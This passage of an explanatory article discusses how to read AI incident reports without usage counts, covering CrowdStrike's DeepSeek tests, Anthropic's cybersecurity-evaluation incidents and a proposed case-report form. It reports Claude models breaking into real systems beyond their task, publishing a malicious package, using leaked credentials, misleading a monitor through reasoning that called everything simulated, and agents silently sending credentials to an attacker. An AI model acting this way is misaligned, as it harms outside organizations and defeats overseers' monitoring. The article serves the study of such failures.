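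In a follow-up, CrowdStrike repeatedly asked the model for a complete website related to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. Every version had severe security flaws, and 35% protected users' passwords poorly or not at all. Websites for a football fan club had much milder flaws.

CrowdStrike's results come from an experiment with a known number of trials, but they also appear in the OECD's incident database. *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), the database entry, covers press reports of the tests and classes the flawed code as harm that has already occurred. A count of entries in such a database may therefore include experiments as well as events in real use.

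### Four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to attack a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup gave it access.

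The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target in four runs. An unreleased research model and an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused the other two incidents, bringing the total to seven runs.

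Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet. The search missed a group of transcripts, one of which contained the fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

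These totals give very different rates, about 1 in 23,500 (six runs in 141,000) and about 1 in 69 million (seven in 481 million). Most of the transcripts in the larger search probably gave Claude no opportunity to attack a real system, so neither rate is the chance that Claude will attack when it has one. To calculate that chance, an evaluator would have to count the runs in which a model could reach the internet, had instructions to attack something and couldn't succeed by permitted means.

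Anthropic recreated those conditions in a simulation in which an automated tester tried to provoke misbehavior. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions arise in real use.

In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. Believing they were in a test seems to have made the models behave worse here. But they were right that the situation was simulated, so the result may not carry over to real systems.

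Anthropic also restarted the original runs at chosen points and changed one detail at a time. It showed other copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident piece by piece, without the earlier conversation, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, compared with only 1% for the model during the incident.

Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what the model said more than what it did. When signs of a real network appeared just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, it said the target might be real about 88% of the time, up from about 11%, but it still took actions outside the test environment about 45% of the time. A plain statement that the server was on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

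Restarting a run can also show that good behavior was lucky. The research model had stopped its attack after realizing that its target was real. When Anthropic reran it from that point, it stopped only about 5% of the time.

These experiments changed Anthropic's explanation. In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and considered them closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept calling the internet a simulation. In September, Anthropic said it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It now blames biased reasoning and a reckless pursuit of the task.

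The faulty setup can't explain every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions after the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given it internet access.

Anthropic hadn't found misalignment this severe in tests before release. None of those tests had combined mixed evidence about whether a network was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. One of Anthropic's monitors would probably also have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. OpenAI's graders also read the reasoning when they look for misalignment, so a model's mistaken reasoning could mislead them too.

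### What a report without a denominator can prove

A well-documented incident proves that a model can behave in a certain way under certain conditions. If the model had passed its tests, the incident also proves that the tests missed something. It can't show how often the behavior occurs, because the number of reports depends on more than the failure rate:

**reports = uses × failure rate × share of failures noticed × share of those reported**

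Suppose one model has 20 reports and another has two. If the first gets 100 times as much use, and people notice and report the same share of each model's failures, its failure rate is a tenth of the second's. Trends are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's count rose from three incidents to four because the company searched more transcripts and found one that had happened back in January.

A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, especially if the harm is hard to see. The coding agents in the *SilentCall* experiments sent users' credentials to an attacker without mentioning it in their replies, so a user would have had little reason to file a report.

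An evaluator who knows that a model has been used at most *n* times can get a lower limit on its failure rate from a single failure. If the rate is below 0.05/*n*, the chance of seeing any failures in *n* uses is less than 5%. One failure in at most a million uses therefore suggests a rate above 1 in 20 million. This limit assumes that the evaluator chose the model and the behavior in advance. Someone who looks through hundreds of models and behaviors will find some failures that had only a 5% chance of happening.

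### Clinical case reports for AI models

Doctors often learn about a new disease from case reports, which describe individual patients, before anyone can measure how common it is. They first recognized AIDS through a cluster of reports about unusual infections in young men. Jeong (2026), in *M-CARE*, proposes a similar standard form for AI models. Its 13 sections record, among other things, the model's version and instructions, what someone noticed, how they observed it, and what else could explain it. Each report also receives one of four evidence levels:

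1. An unverified account, which may come from the model itself.
2. A structured observation with partial controls.
3. A controlled experiment that changes one thing at a time.
4. A controlled experiment that a different research group has replicated.

Such a form could prevent some of the confusion in existing incident reports. It would make clear that CrowdStrike's finding came from an experiment, and that Anthropic's first explanation relied on the models' own reasoning. However, none of its 13 sections covers how many times the model was used without the problem, so readers still couldn't calculate a failure rate from a collection of these reports.

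The form is part of a larger program described in *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026), which outlines 15 branches of medicine for AI models and five layers of diagnosis. Only the first layer, which examines a model's internals, has working tools. The second, which profiles behavior, has a design that nobody has validated at scale. The other three, which cover the model's instructions and surroundings, the mechanisms behind its behavior, and changes over time, are still concepts.

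The evidence for the case reports is thin. Of Jeong's 20 cases, eight are at the lowest evidence level, 11 at the second and one at the third. No other group has replicated any of them. All eight lowest-level cases come from a single AI agent that described its own behavior on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. In one, the agent reported receiving 76 ambiguous instructions in 30 days and asking no clarifying questions.

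Jeong acknowledges that the agent's reports may be inaccurate and that several of its supposed disorders may be parts of a single pattern. Anthropic's experiments give another reason to distrust a model's account of itself. When asked normally, Mythos 5 admitted 13% of the time that its actions might be harmful. The rate was 27% when it was promised that its answer would stay private.

In the one controlled experiment, two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or betray each other. Without special instructions, both cooperated in about 95% of rounds. When Jeong told one copy to be aggressive and win, and the other to be careful and never lose, cooperation fell to about 20%. Even with only ten games in each condition, this is strong evidence that the instructions changed how the model played. But few people would have doubted that, and it provides little evidence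 about whether the other 19 cases describe real disorders.

Jeong also scores five games from 0 to 1 according to how much instructions changed the models' play. These scores depend heavily on how Jeong rescaled the results. In the board game Avalon, the word game Codenames and chess, the measured changes were nearly equal (0.22, 0.22 and 0.24), but the final scores differed widely (0.58, 0.35 and 0.10). Jeong warns against reading much into the gaps between scores but considers the ranking robust. Without the rescaling, chess would rank slightly above the other two instead of last.
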